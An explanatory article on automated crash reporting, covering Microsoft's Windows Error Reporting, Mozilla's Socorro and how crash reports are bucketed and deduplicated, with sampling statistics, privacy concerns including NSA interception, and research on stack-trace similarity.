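# Automated crash reporting and the skewed distribution of software failures

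## What is a crash report, and why collect them automatically?

Automated crash reporting lets software makers learn what goes wrong on their users' computers. When a program stops working, separate code on the same machine copies a small part of the program's memory and adds details such as the program's name and version. It then sends this crash report to the maker over the internet, usually with the user's permission. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser) all run such systems. Crash reports are a form of telemetry, which is data that software automatically sends back to its maker after release. Programmers use them to work out what went wrong and to choose what to fix first, since a small share of a program's flaws tends to cause most of its crashes.

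### Bugs, failures and crashes

Suppose that schools use a small program to print the average mark of each class. In simplified form, with whole-number marks, it has three functions:

```
main:
    for each class in the school's file:
        print_class(class)

print_class(class):
    print the class's name and average(class.marks)

average(marks):
    return (sum of marks) / (number of marks)
```

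The program works for every class that has marks. For a new class with no marks, `average` divides by zero, which has no answer, so the program stops.

The mistake in `average` is a bug, a flaw that has been in the code since the day the programmer wrote it, whether or not anyone has run into it. A failure is one occasion on which the program does something other than what the programmer intended. If four hundred schools each open one new class in September and run the program once, a single bug causes four hundred failures. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, a 2009 account of Microsoft's reporting system by Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues at the company, makes the same distinction. It defines a bug as a root cause in program code and uses the word "error" for each separate event that follows from it.

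A crash is a failure that stops the program or the whole computer, so the operating system can detect it. In the school program, the processor reaches a division it cannot carry out and hands control to the operating system. The operating system looks for code in the program to handle the error, finds none, and shuts the program down. An attempt to read from a memory address that does not exist usually ends the same way. If the fault is in the core of the operating system, the whole machine stops, and Windows shows a blue screen.

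Many failures are not crashes. If a teacher leaves one pupil's mark blank and the program stores the blank as a zero, `average` prints a number that is too low. The program keeps running, and the operating system does not intervene.

### What the report contains

At the moment of the crash all three functions are unfinished, because `main` has called `print_class`, which has called `average`. The computer keeps track of unfinished calls in a region of memory known as the stack, so that each function can resume when the one it called is done. A stack trace is the list of those functions, innermost first:

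```
average
print_class
main
```

A programmer can see from this list where the program stopped and how it got there. To find out that the class had no marks, the programmer also needs some of the data the program was working on.

A complete copy of the program's memory would contain the data, but such copies are usually too large to send, as Chromium's *Crashpad Overview Design* (2017) explains in describing the code that Google's browser project uses to capture crashes. Reporting systems therefore send a minidump, a small extract. In Windows Error Reporting (WER), the Microsoft system, Glerum and colleagues list the contents as follows:

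- the processor's registers, which hold the few values it is handling at that instant;
- the stack of every thread, a thread being one of the lines of work that a program pursues in parallel;
- the list of loaded modules, meaning the program file and the shared libraries it uses, with selected data from each;
- small areas of memory that the program's authors marked in advance as worth keeping;
- 256 bytes of code around the instruction that each thread had reached.

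A minidump can leave out the rest of the code because the list of modules identifies the exact versions, and the maker can look up its own copies. For the school program, a minidump would very likely show a zero where the number of marks should be, and the programmer could fix the bug in minutes. But Mozilla warns its developers in *Understanding crash reports* that many reports do not hold enough data to explain the crash.

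### What makers knew before

For most of the history of the personal computer, makers had little of this information. Steven Sinofsky, who helped lead the development of Microsoft Office in those years, describes the period in Hardcore Software's *061. BSoD to Watson*. When a program crashed, Windows 3.0 displayed the message "unrecoverable application error" and a single OK button. The next version showed the program, the module and the memory address at which it had stopped. Customers read these details over the phone to support staff, who typed them into a database. Developers received a monthly list of crashes but could do almost nothing with it, because it showed where each crash had occurred but not the state of the machine, the steps that led up to the crash or the other programs that were running.

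They also didn't know how many crashes there were. In *Full Text of 10/02 Ballmer Memo*, a letter to customers, Microsoft's chief executive Ballmer (2002) wrote that people rarely contacted support about a crash and simply closed the program. Sinofsky, however, remembers crashes as the most common subject of calls to Microsoft's support line. Both can be right, because if crashes were common enough, the few users who called about them would still outnumber the callers with any other complaint. Large companies also had to run their own help desks, so many complaints never reached Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Dr. Watson*, a post on a company blog, the firm had no idea how often the blue screen appeared.

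The callers could describe only symptoms, and a symptom can be far from its cause. Hardcore Software gives an example from an early version of the spreadsheet program Excel. A Windows settings file had the heading "[Sindogs]" instead of "[Windows]", though the word "Sindogs" appeared nowhere in anyone's code. Testers could reproduce the damage only by making a machine draw and print charts for many hours. The cause was a bug in the Windows drawing code that corrupted memory when someone added arrows to a chart and printed it on a dot-matrix printer, and no caller would have thought to mention the arrows.

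Microsoft's first remedy was a recorder called Dr. Watson, which saved details of the computer's state when a program crashed. It came with Windows 3.1, but using it required patience from customers. Support staff would ask them to restart the computer with the recorder running, make the crash happen again and email the file. Some crashes can't be reproduced on request. According to the Chromium project, two common reasons are that the crash depends on a particular combination of software versions or on a race, in which the outcome depends on which of two threads reaches a piece of data first.

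Glerum and colleagues examined records for Windows, Internet Explorer, the SQL database and several Office programs, and found that a bug reported by Windows Error Reporting (WER) was 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to be fixed as one reported by a person. They attribute the difference to the automatic report recording the program's internal state, while a person's report describes its outward symptoms. That explanation is plausible, but the ratio alone doesn't establish it, because people also report confusing menus and odd-looking results, which a team may have other reasons to leave as they are.

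### From filmed memory to Windows Error Reporting

Programmers have wanted to inspect the memory of failed programs for about as long as computers have existed. In 1951, when a program crashed on Whirlwind I, a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the contents of memory appeared on a cathode-ray tube as base-8 numbers. An automatic camera photographed the screen, and the programmer received the microfilm the next morning. Glerum and colleagues take this story from private correspondence, but Adams, who had headed the group that supported the machine's scientific users, also recalls the camera. In *A batch-processing operating system for the Whirlwind I computer* (1987), he says it recorded memory dumps for later study, though he gives no exact date. Photographing the entire memory was practical because it held less than three kilobytes at the end of 1951.

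Two years later Whirlwind's engineers replaced its storage tubes with magnetic cores, which the industry then used for about fifteen years, so programmers still call a full copy of a program's memory a core dump. Later systems wrote the dump to disk, and some left out shared code to save space. Eventually computers could send their dumps to the manufacturer over a telecommunications network. An expert still had to read each one, which was reasonable when computers were few and expensive, but by the late 1990s tens of millions of machines ran Windows and Office.

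WER grew out of two tools that Microsoft teams had developed separately. The Windows team had a program that examined a core dump and identified the most likely cause of the crash, and planned a website where administrators would upload their dumps by hand. The Office team had a program that collected a minidump when a program crashed and sent it to Microsoft automatically. The Office tool began with a two-page memo written in December 1998 by Kirk Glerum, later the first author of the 2009 paper. The memo, as reproduced in Hardcore Software, proposed that a crashed program should contact Microsoft, install a fix if one existed, and otherwise send its stack trace so that someone could write one.

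Eric LeVine of Microsoft, who later managed the project, told the journalist Lidia Jean Kott that his first reaction was "That's insane", because he expected the reports to bring down every server they reached. In the early days Glerum read all the reports himself, and Kott reports in *The Errors of Our Ways* that he sometimes needed twenty hours to get through one day's crashes. Once the two tools were joined, the first step no longer required a person to read the reports.

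The date of the merger depends on which event one counts. The shorter 2011 version of the Microsoft paper *Debugging in the (Very) Large* dates the decision to combine the tools to 1999 and says that the first million reports arrived within eight months of deployment that year. Kott gives 2001, when Windows XP brought the feature to the general public.

WER was probably not the first system to send crash data from ordinary users' computers over the internet, although Glerum and colleagues write that WER predates Talkback, a similar tool that Mozilla used. A configuration file from Netscape (2005), whose browser was the ancestor of Firefox, carries a copyright line of 1997–1998 and shows that Netscape's "Quality Feedback Agent" was based on Talkback. Microsoft also makes the narrower claims that WER was the first system to diagnose crashes automatically, the first to request more data only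 when programmers needed it, and the first to direct users to an existing fix based on the diagnosis. These claims do not depend on Talkback's date.

### The systems in use today

WER remains part of Windows, and other large software makers have built equivalents. When Firefox crashes, its crash reporter produces a minidump and notes about the circumstances. If the user agrees, it sends them to Socorro, the processing system described in Mozilla's *Overview*. When customers agree to share crash reports with app developers, Apple passes the reports on. A developer may face a long list, so Apple's tool for viewing the reports puts the crashes that occurred on the most devices first, according to *About Crashes organizer*.

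Google collects crash data from Android phones whose owners allow it. *Android vitals* sets a threshold of 1.09% for the share of an app's daily users who experience a crash, and Google's app store may show an app less prominently if it exceeds that threshold.

Developers have recently begun using AI to interpret crash reports. The 2026 edition of Apple's *Acquiring crash reports and diagnostic logs* describes a button in the developer's tool that sends the stack trace to a coding assistant, which suggests a cause and a fix. Google's Gemini model also summarizes Android crashes. The reports are still collected much as they were in Glerum's memo.

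### Three conditions

Choosing which bugs to fix by counting crash reports works only if the failures meet three conditions. The same bug must recur often enough for its count to be meaningful. The failures must be reported automatically, which in practice means that a machine can recognise them; Microsoft's *About WER* limits Windows Error Reporting to problems "that Windows can detect". And someone must be able to trace the failures to a cause that can be changed, a step known as attribution.

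The empty-class bug in the school program meets all three conditions. Four hundred schools hit the same bug, the operating system detects it each time, and the stack trace leads to a line that a programmer can rewrite. The bug that stores a blank mark as zero may be just as frequent, but it fails the second condition because the operating system doesn't detect it, so Microsoft or anyone else could collect crash reports for years without learning of it. Ordinary software, with a record of more than twenty-five years, is the first test of how often the three conditions hold, and AI systems are a second, harder test.

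A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Engineers write the code that runs the model, but the model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights come from training, in which a computer runs the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the results. If a language model gives a school the wrong class average, the processor has still carried out every instruction correctly, and there may be no faulty line, like the one in `average`, for a programmer to rewrite.

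## How does a crash on one computer reach the programmer who can fix it?

Suppose the school program runs on Windows and crashes when a teacher opens a class that has no marks yet. Windows Error Reporting (WER) sends a report of the crash from the teacher's computer through a web server and a database to a programmer's screen. Glerum and colleagues described this route in 2009, and the WER figures below come from their paper. Microsoft has since changed the encryption and the consent rules, but its current guidance for administrators, *Windows Error Reporting and Windows diagnostics enablement guidance*, still describes a service that collects problem reports and offers users any available solution.

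### On the user's computer

Programmers call an event such as the division by zero an exception. Since nothing in the school program handles it, a default handler in Windows starts a report. A program that hangs may never raise an exception, so Windows also starts a report when a program has not responded to the user's input for five seconds. After a blue screen, Windows must restart before it can look for a memory dump in the page file, an area of the disk that serves as extra memory. Failed installations also trigger reports, and programs can file their own.

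A separate program, `werfault.exe`, then requests the user's permission to send the report. In 2009 the default answer was no. Users could also accept or refuse all future reports at once. Company administrators could switch reporting off for everyone, make it compulsory or direct the reports to their own server. If the computer is offline, the report waits in a queue.

WER also computes a bucket label on the user's computer. The label is a short description of where the crash happened, and it should come out the same on every computer that hits the same bug. For the school program it might contain these invented values:

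```
program:    marks.exe, version 2.1
module:     stats.dll, version 1.4
offset:     0x1A40
exception:  division by zero
```

The offset is the distance from the start of the module to the instruction that failed. The same crash at a second school with the same version of the program would produce the same label, so Microsoft could count the two crashes together without seeing either computer's memory. Labeling a blue screen takes more work. The computer sends a minidump, and Microsoft's servers help derive the label from it.

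### Four requests to the server

The user's computer then makes up to four requests to Microsoft over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use.

| Stage | What the computer sends | What it learns | Encrypted in 2009? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bucket label | Whether Microsoft wants more data | No |
| 2 | A request for details | Which data to collect | Yes |
| 3 | The data, in a compressed file | | Yes |
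| 4 | Notice that it has finished | A link to a fix, if one exists | Yes |

The computer first requests a small, static web page. If Microsoft already has enough data about the bug, the exchange ends there, as it did for over 90% of reports. So when the four-hundredth school opens an empty class, its computer sends a few words and numbers but none of the contents of its memory.

Glerum and colleagues call this approach progressive data collection. By default, WER tried to collect three memory dumps for each bucket every 30 days. Three would be plenty for the school program, since every dump would contain the same zero. For a harder bug, a programmer could request more data on WER's website. The service then deleted the bucket's fixed page, so the next computers to hit the bug went on to the second stage and received the new instructions. Programmers could ask for the program's entire memory,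 its log files and settings, or minidumps of other programs it had been waiting for. At one moment the servers held requests for full memory dumps in 1,503 buckets. One team gathered 100,000 dumps from a single bucket to find out why its program kept hanging.

WER could also change what a computer recorded the next time the program ran. To find a memory leak, for instance, Windows would record which functions had reserved each block of memory and, when the program closed, report the blocks that the program could no longer reach.

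All of this assumes that the crash will happen again. Windows XP normally saved only a minidump after a blue screen, and if Microsoft then asked for more data, the computer might never crash the same way again. Windows Vista instead saved a complete dump of the core of the operating system on the user's disk. It sent Microsoft a minidump extracted from that file, and WER could request the rest later.

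### Why two database servers were enough

Crash reports can arrive in bursts. In February 2007, malware called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart in an endless loop, and within weeks infected computers were sending almost 1.2 million reports a day. One computer sent 27,000 reports. Microsoft built WER to handle at least 100 million reports a day.

If the service wrote each of those reports to a database as it arrived, the database would have to handle more than 1,100 a second on average. Instead, WER used twenty web servers to answer the first request with the fixed page, which takes a web server almost no work, and each server kept an ordinary log of its requests. Once a day, a separate job counted the reports in the logs and added the totals to the database, with one update per server. If nine in ten reports ended at the first stage, only about ten million would need further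 processing on a day with 100 million reports.

One pair of database servers could therefore record every failure that about a billion computers reported. The whole service had some 60 servers. Six of them held copies of the data for programmers to search, so that a slow search would not delay the recording of new crashes. The service could store up to six months of uploaded dumps. Microsoft's current guidance for administrators does not include comparable figures, so the present load and the share of reports that end at the first stage are unclear.

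This design separates counting crashes from diagnosing them. To decide which bug to fix first, programmers count all the reports of each bug, which requires only a label on each report. To understand a bug, they need the contents of memory, but only from a few computers.

### Back to the user and on to the programmer

WER kept a list that matched buckets to solutions. Each solution was the address of a web page with an update or instructions, and one entry could cover many buckets. For example, any crash in the original release of Word 2003 led to a link to the latest collection of fixes for Office. In 2009, 47% of reports about crashes in the core of Windows led to a link to a software update. Many users were running old versions without knowing it, so a fix was already available when the crash happened.

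The computer requests a solution in the last stage of the four-stage exchange, but the few facts in the label can be enough to find one. Microsoft's *Manage Privacy*, written for Windows 8 and 8.1, describes a setting under which Windows checks for a solution by sending only basic details, such as the names and versions of the program and module. Windows then asks permission before it sends anything more.

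If a report matches no bug that Microsoft has already resolved, WER passes it to programmers, who usually start with the buckets that contain the most reports. WER's software analyses the dumps and looks up function names in an archive of debugging symbols, files that record which function occupies which part of a module. In 2009, over 700 outside companies also used the service through a free website. Outside developers can now use Microsoft's *Health report*, which shows their apps' crashes over the past 72 hours or 30 days, with stack traces and dump files where these exist.

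If a computer cannot start Windows, its user cannot open a link to a fix on it. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes a newer Windows feature for this case. After repeated failures to start, the computer switches to a small recovery system, connects to the network and searches Windows Update for a fix. In a widespread outage, Microsoft analyses crash data from the affected machines.

### The Firefox route

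Mozilla's system, Socorro, does more of the work on the server. Once the user agrees, Firefox's crash reporter normally sends the whole report at once. The report contains the minidump and annotations, which are labelled facts such as the version number. A program called the collector accepts or rejects the report. If it accepts the report, it returns an identifier and places the report in a queue. Firefox keeps the identifier so that users can look up their own crashes.

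A second program, the processor, then reconstructs the stack trace. The minidump holds only numerical addresses, which the processor turns into function names using symbol files. It then builds a signature, Mozilla's equivalent of a bucket label, from the function names in the thread that crashed. For example, Mozilla's *Glossary* includes the signature `shutdownhang | nsThreadManager::SpinEventLoopUntilInternal`, which means that Firefox got stuck while closing and includes the name of the function involved. If a symbol file was missing at first, Mozilla can add it and process the old reports again, which would be harder if users' computers had sent only a label.

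Mozilla publishes the results on a website called Crash Stats, which lists the most frequent signatures as "Top Crashers". The number of reports can be misleading when one computer sends many of them, like the computer with Renos that sent 27,000. Mozilla's developers had often seen signatures with many reports from very few users, mainly in test versions of Firefox, so they added the number of separate installations to the list.

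### Does a 10% sample rank the crashes correctly?

WER counted every report that reached it, but Socorro has long processed only a sample. In 2010 Mozilla hoped to process every report, because it found the many rare crashes "increasingly interesting". Mozilla's *Sampling Crash Volumes, Rates and Rarity for Socorro Samples* (2012) describes a system that stored every report and processed one in ten. Some engineers and managers who used the data doubted that the sample's top 100 crashes were the true top 100. To check, the team processed every report from one week in March 2011, just after the release of Firefox 4, and counted 2.2 million reports with 84,760 different signatures.

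The post gives these totals and the questions but not the results, though the arithmetic of random sampling is enough to answer much of the question. Suppose a signature has *n* reports, each with a one-in-ten chance of selection. The sample will contain about *n*/10 of them, with a standard deviation of √(*n* × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3√*n*. Multiplying the sample count by ten estimates *n* with a typical error of 3√*n*, which is 3/√*n* as a fraction of *n*.

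The typical error is 3% for a signature with 10,000 reports and 30% for one with 100. A sample will put two signatures with 10,000 and 9,000 reports in the wrong order less than 1% of the time, but it will do so more than a third of the time if they have 100 and 90. The sample's top 100 will probably differ from the true list near the bottom, where neighbouring signatures may have almost equal counts, but a programmer loses little by fixing the 101st most common crash before the 100th.

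But a crash signature with only one report has a 90% chance of being absent from the sample, and the average signature in the 2011 count had only 26 reports. A 10% sample is therefore good enough for choosing which common bugs to fix first but poor for counting different bugs.

Mozilla still samples crash reports, and its glossary says that the collector accepts only 10% of those from the standard release of Firefox on Windows. In 2012 Mozilla stored the reports it did not process, but it no longer does. The post *Crash pings (Telemetry) and crash reports (Socorro/Crash Stats)* gives privacy as the reason, because the reports contain the contents of memory and Mozilla wants to hold as little of that as possible. The post also warns that the reports may not be representative because they come only from users who chose to send them, a problem that processing every report would not fix.

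### What a report can reveal

A dump from a word processor may contain part of the letter the user was writing. Glerum and colleagues acknowledge that WER could not find and remove personal data in a dump, because nothing in the dump marks which bytes are personal. Microsoft instead limited how much memory it collected and allowed its staff to use the data only for debugging and improving programs. Microsoft's current privacy page, *Diagnostics, feedback, and privacy in Windows*, warns that the memory collected after a crash may include parts of a file that was in use.

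Mozilla treats every field of crash data as protected until a review approves it for publication. Visitors to Crash Stats therefore cannot see the address of the web page a user was visiting unless Mozilla has given them special access. Mozilla's crash reporter has also had bugs, some of which sent reports without the user's consent. The collector now rejects reports that show signs of those bugs.

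The label reveals less than a dump, and Microsoft at first sent it unencrypted. Glerum and colleagues explain that it held no customer data and that unencrypted requests took the fewest resources to serve. But anyone who intercepted the label could learn which program the computer ran, which version it was, and where it had crashed. An attacker could use those details to choose how to break in.

In 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was doing this. According to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information* (2017), the agency's hacking unit could single out a target's computer by an identifier such as its internet address. HuffPost's *NSA Uses Windows Error Messages To Spy On People* quotes an NSA presentation that called the crash reports a "neat way" to gain "passive access". The access was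 passive because the unit could read only what the computer sent, but this data could include clues to the computer's weaknesses. One NSA document showed a mock version of Microsoft's error message, with a warning that foreign spies might intercept the report.

CBS News' *Microsoft responds to report NSA snooped in Windows* quotes Microsoft as saying it gave no government "direct or unfettered access" to customers' data. But an agency that reads unencrypted traffic on its way to Microsoft doesn't need the company to give it access. The security firm Websense saw unencrypted crash reports as a major risk to organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Unencrypted Windows crash reports a ‘significant advantage’ for hackers, spies*. It advised organisations to send the reports to their own server first and encrypt them there before forwarding them to Microsoft.

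Crash reports can also help defenders detect attacks. Attempts to break into a program often fail, and a failed attempt may crash it. The security company Leviathan built a system that looks for such crashes in WER reports. The company's chief executive told Dark Reading in *How Windows 'Crash Dumps' Aid Defenders* that the system detected about 80% of attacks.

Microsoft began encrypting the first stage with an update whose files date from late January 2014. Microsoft's *The first stage of the WER protocol is not SSL encrypted* says that the update extended the second stage's encryption to the first on Windows Vista, Windows 7 and two server versions. The notice calls this a precaution and does not mention the NSA. According to Microsoft's documentation, Windows 8 and 8.1 also encrypt the basic details. Current versions also use certificate pinning, so the computer accepts only the particular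 proof of identity it expects from Microsoft's server. An eavesdropper with a different but apparently valid certificate could not pose as Microsoft.

Since 2009, the rules on consent have become looser in some ways and stricter in others. Microsoft now divides the data that Windows sends into "required" and "optional". Required data includes the fact that a program crashed or hung. Sending a dump needs further permission, which users can give by agreeing to send optional data. Microsoft's *Changes to Windows diagnostic data collection* also describes controls that let administrators switch diagnostic data off or restrict dumps to the smaller kinds.

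In 2009 WER also erased serial numbers and other known identifiers before it sent a report. Windows diagnostic data now carries at least one identifier that can help Microsoft recognise an individual user on an individual device. Such an identifier could let Microsoft tell whether 27,000 crashes came from one computer or from 27,000, but it makes the reports less anonymous than they were.

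## How do reporting systems decide that two crashes share a cause?

Before programmers can count how often a bug causes a crash, software has to group the crash reports by cause, usually without a person reading any of them. Windows Error Reporting (WER) calls these groups buckets. Glerum and colleagues write that each bucket should ideally contain all the reports of a single bug and no others, but they know of no algorithm that achieves this.

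A reporting system can mistakenly split one bug across several buckets. If 250 schools run version 2.1 of the school program and 150 run version 2.2, the empty-class bug will produce two labels, because the version number is part of the label. Each bucket makes the bug look rarer than it is, and two programmers may investigate it separately. A system can also mistakenly merge several bugs into one bucket. A programmer may then fix one of them and close the bucket while users keep running into the others.

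Glerum and colleagues expected the mistake of merging two bugs to correct itself, because reports that keep arriving after the first bug is fixed come from the second. Later reports don't reveal in the same way that one bug has been split into several. Splitting also adds spurious rare bugs to the totals, which affects any measurement of how unevenly failures are spread.

### The two passes of Windows Error Reporting

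The first pass builds the label on the user's computer. In one sample, these labels sorted 300 million reports into 25 million buckets, an average of twelve reports per bucket. The offset, which gives the position of the failed instruction, accounted for 68% of the buckets.

Most labelling rules exist to keep different bugs apart. They can also split reports of the same bug, since a small change to a module can shift the offsets of all the code after it. A few rules help keep such reports together. Programmers often write asserts, checks for conditions that should never arise, and some programs give every assert a permanent tag. WER labels a failed assert by its tag instead of its position, so the label stays the same when the code moves. Sometimes WER merged reports only because it had too little information. Windows XP had no way to trace what a frozen program was waiting for, so WER put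 all hangs of one version of a program into one bucket.

The second pass runs on Microsoft's servers when a memory dump arrives. In 2009 the analysis program had roughly 100,000 lines of code and applied some 500 rules, and its developers were adding about one rule a week. Some of the rules set aside reports that no programmer could use. For example, the program compares the code in the dump with Microsoft's own copy. If a single bit differs, the likely cause is faulty memory in the user's computer.

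The most important rules decide which entry, or frame, of the stack trace to blame. The function in the innermost frame is often innocent. The standard function `memcpy`, which copies bytes from one place to another, will crash if its caller gives it a bad address. WER therefore gives each frame a priority:

- 0 for functions that are never the root cause, such as `memcpy`;
- 1 for the core of the operating system;
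- 2 for core drivers;
- 3 for other Windows code, such as the desktop shell;
- 4 for most other code;
- 5 for frames that are known to have caused an error, such as a function whose assert has just failed.

The program starts at the innermost frame and works outwards. It changes its candidate only when it reaches a frame with a higher priority than every frame before it. Suppose the school program crashes while a teacher is copying a class list into another program:

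| Frame | Function | Belongs to | Priority | Candidate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `memcpy` | standard library | 0 | `memcpy` |
| 1 | `shell_copy` | Windows shell | 3 | `shell_copy` |
| 2 | `copy_names` | school program | 4 | `copy_names` |
| 3 | `export_class` | school program | 4 | `copy_names` |
| 4 | `main` | school program | 4 | `copy_names` |

The last two frames only equal the priority of `copy_names`, so `copy_names` remains the candidate and WER attributes the crash to it. Without the rule, every crash of the school program at that point in `memcpy` would go into one bucket, whichever function had supplied the bad address.

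The bug may actually be in `export_class`, in which case WER has attributed the crash to the wrong function. A later section discusses this problem. The bucket's count is still correct if WER attributes every crash from that bug, and no crashes from other bugs, to `copy_names`.

### How often did WER split a bug?

Glerum and colleagues estimated the rate of splitting from a preview of Office 2010 that 9,000 Microsoft employees had installed. The figures are percentages of all reports for each program:

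| Program | In a second bucket for the same bug | Alone in a bucket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | 7.7% | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| Excel | 17.2% | 4.4% | 21.6% |
| Word | 19.3% | 8.8% | 28.1% |
| PowerPoint | 30.6% | 6.2% | 36.8% |

The first column counts reports known to be misplaced, because programmers had examined a second bucket and found that it came from a bug they already knew. For the second column, the WER team assumed that every report alone in its bucket belonged in another one, because ten years of very large samples had taught them that real bugs always occur more than once.

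The WER team's assumption may be right for a billion computers, but it is doubtful for the 9,000 people in the preview. Suppose a bug is expected to cause λ failures during the preview and the failures occur independently. The chance of exactly one report is λe^(−λ), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). Among such bugs that are reported at all, the share reported exactly once is therefore λ/(e^λ − 1). That share is 3% for λ = 5, 58% for λ = 1 and 95% for λ = 0.1. A billion is about 110,000 times 9,000, so at the same rate of use the bug with λ = 0.1 would cause about 11,000 failures on a billion computers.

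Data from public issue trackers, where people decide which reports are duplicates, are also a reason for caution. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) used crash reports from four open-source projects. In Eclipse, NetBeans and Gnome, between 87% and 91% of the buckets held a single report, but in Ubuntu only 8% did. These figures are inconclusive because the people who sorted the reports may have missed duplicates.

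If every one-report bucket in the Office preview came from its own rare bug, Outlook's total falls from 17.7% to 7.7%, but PowerPoint's falls only from 36.8% to 30.6%. So whatever one assumes about single reports, WER often split bugs in at least some programs. The totals may even be too low, although Glerum and colleagues describe them as an upper bound. The first column includes only duplicates that programmers had noticed, and buckets that nobody had opened could hold more.

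The evidence on merging is weaker. Microsoft applied its improved rules to stored minidumps from crashes of the Windows core, and between 0.01% and 3.66% of the reports moved to a different bucket, depending on the month. Glerum and colleagues conclude that merging was much rarer than splitting, but this test detects only the mistakes that the new rules corrected.

Programmers could partly make up for splitting by adding the counts of all buckets that pointed to the same function, since crashes at different places in one function often have the same cause. They would then start with the function that had the highest total.

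### Signatures in Firefox

Mozilla's system, Socorro, keeps several frames, whereas WER picks one. According to Mozilla's *Signature Generation*, the software reads the stack of the crashed thread from the innermost frame outwards and checks function names against several lists. If it finds a name on the "sentinel" list, it discards everything above that frame. It skips names on the "irrelevant" list, which covers functions that differ between operating systems and code that runs only after something has gone wrong. It adds names on the "prefix" list to the signature and keeps reading. The signature ends with the first name that is on none of the lists.

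If `memcpy` and `shell_copy` were on the prefix list, the crash in the table above would have the signature `memcpy | shell_copy | copy_names`. If the list contained only `memcpy`, the signature would end at `shell_copy` and also cover crashes that began in other parts of the program. Further rules add facts that the stack doesn't show, such as the computer having run out of memory.

Mozilla describes choosing between coarse and fine signatures as a continual adjustment. Coarse signatures group unrelated crashes together, while fine ones produce groups so small that developers are unlikely to look at them. Anyone can propose a change to the signature lists, and Mozilla can then reprocess the affected reports. Developers sometimes make signatures finer for a while to study one kind of crash.

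Splitting remains common enough that researchers have tried to rejoin signatures afterwards. *Improving bug management using correlations in crash reports* proposes rules for recognising signatures that belong to the same bug or to linked bugs. Using stack traces alone, the rules achieved 91% precision and 87% recall for Firefox, meaning that 91% of the matches they found were correct and that they found 87% of all the true matches. For Eclipse, precision was 76% and recall was 61%.

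### How many frames should have to match?

The simplest way to group crashes is to require the innermost few frames to be identical. Tools usually reduce those frames to a short code called a stack hash and compare the codes. Suppose that `format` and `reformat` each contain a bug that damages a piece of text, and that the program crashes later, when `output` tries to use it:

```
f -> format   -> prepare -> output   (crash)
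g -> format   -> prepare -> output   (crash)
h -> reformat -> prepare -> output   (crash)
```

Comparing the last three functions correctly identifies two bugs. Comparing only the last two merges all the crashes into one group, and comparing four splits the crashes from the bug in `format` into two groups. No fixed number is right for every bug. Some tools therefore compute two hashes, a coarse one from function names and a fine one that adds line numbers and the rest of the stack, as *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) explains. According to that survey, there was no known direct test of the underlying assumption that similar crashes come from similar bugs.

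Klees and colleagues ran such a test in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), which adapts the example above. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones crash it. They fuzzed an old version of `cxxfilt`, a small tool for programmers, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. Its developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 successive versions and ran every input on each. If an input stopped crashing the program after a change, they attributed the crash to the bug that change fixed. They also checked by hand whether each of those changes fixed only one bug.

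Nine bugs caused almost all the crashes. Hashing the top three stack frames divided the crashing inputs into 595 groups, and a single bug produced 362 of the hashes. A cruder method, which counts a crash as new if it took a new path through the code, reported 57,044 distinct crashes. Stack hashing also grouped different bugs together, since about 16% of the hashes came from more than one bug. One bug shared all its hashes with other bugs, so the count could have missed it.

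These results all come from one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether other programs behave the same way. Fuzzers also seek out unusual paths, so crashes from ordinary use would probably have less varied stacks. Researchers still use the method. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well language models find bugs, identifies a crash by its type and up to three function names, and accepts that one defect may be counted several times.

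### Scoring how alike two stacks are

Exact matching treats two stacks that differ in one frame the same as two that share no frames. In the mid-2000s, researchers began to score how similar two stacks are instead. One measure is edit distance, the smallest number of frame insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one stack into the other. If a new version of the school program calls an extra function between `export_class` and `copy_names`, the hash of the whole stack changes, but the edit distance between the old and new stacks is only 1.

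Plain edit distance gives every frame the same weight, although many frames carry little information. Al Mamun and colleagues show two Eclipse reports that come from different bugs but share an error, an innermost frame and a run of 27 frames from the surrounding framework. One remedy, borrowed from search engines, is to give more weight to frames that are rarer across all reports. TraceSim, a 2020 method, combines edit distance with weights for each frame's rarity and position in the stack.

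Microsoft researchers tried similarity scores on WER data. *ReBucket*, published in 2012, compares stacks in pairs and clusters similar reports. On crashes from five Microsoft products, it reached an average F-measure of about 0.88. The F-measure ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a method splits one bug's reports across clusters or combines reports of different bugs.

More recent methods use reports that people have already sorted to learn what makes two stack traces similar. A neural network turns each trace into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in an abstract space. Training moves duplicates closer together and other pairs further apart. The network can learn that two functions with different names play the same role, which edit distance can't detect.

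*Stack Trace Deduplication* (Shibaev, Sushentsev and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind built at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. The system first finds the ten stored traces whose embeddings are closest to that of the new trace. A second network then compares the new trace with each of the ten and scores their similarity, giving extra weight to frames that occur in both. If the best score is high enough, the new report joins that trace's group. Otherwise, it starts a new group.

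Al Mamun and colleagues' system, dedupT, takes a language model already trained on general text and trains it further on pairs of stack traces. The model usually processes a trace's top ten frames together, because an earlier study of bugs whose fix changed a function in the stack trace found that function in the top ten frames about 90% of the time. For each new crash report, dedupT ranks the existing buckets by how similar their closest report is to the new one.

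Both teams tested their systems on the four open-source projects and treated the decisions of the people who had sorted the reports as correct. Both trained on older reports and tested on newer ones. The table gives the share of duplicate reports for which each system ranked the right bucket first. It includes S3M, an older neural method that both teams tested.

| Project | S3M, tested by Shibaev and colleagues | Shibaev and colleagues' system | S3M, tested by Al Mamun and colleagues | dedupT |
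|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 32% | 65% | 61% | 74% |
| Eclipse | 52% | 75% | 64% | 72% |
| NetBeans | 25% | 52% | 53% | 68% |
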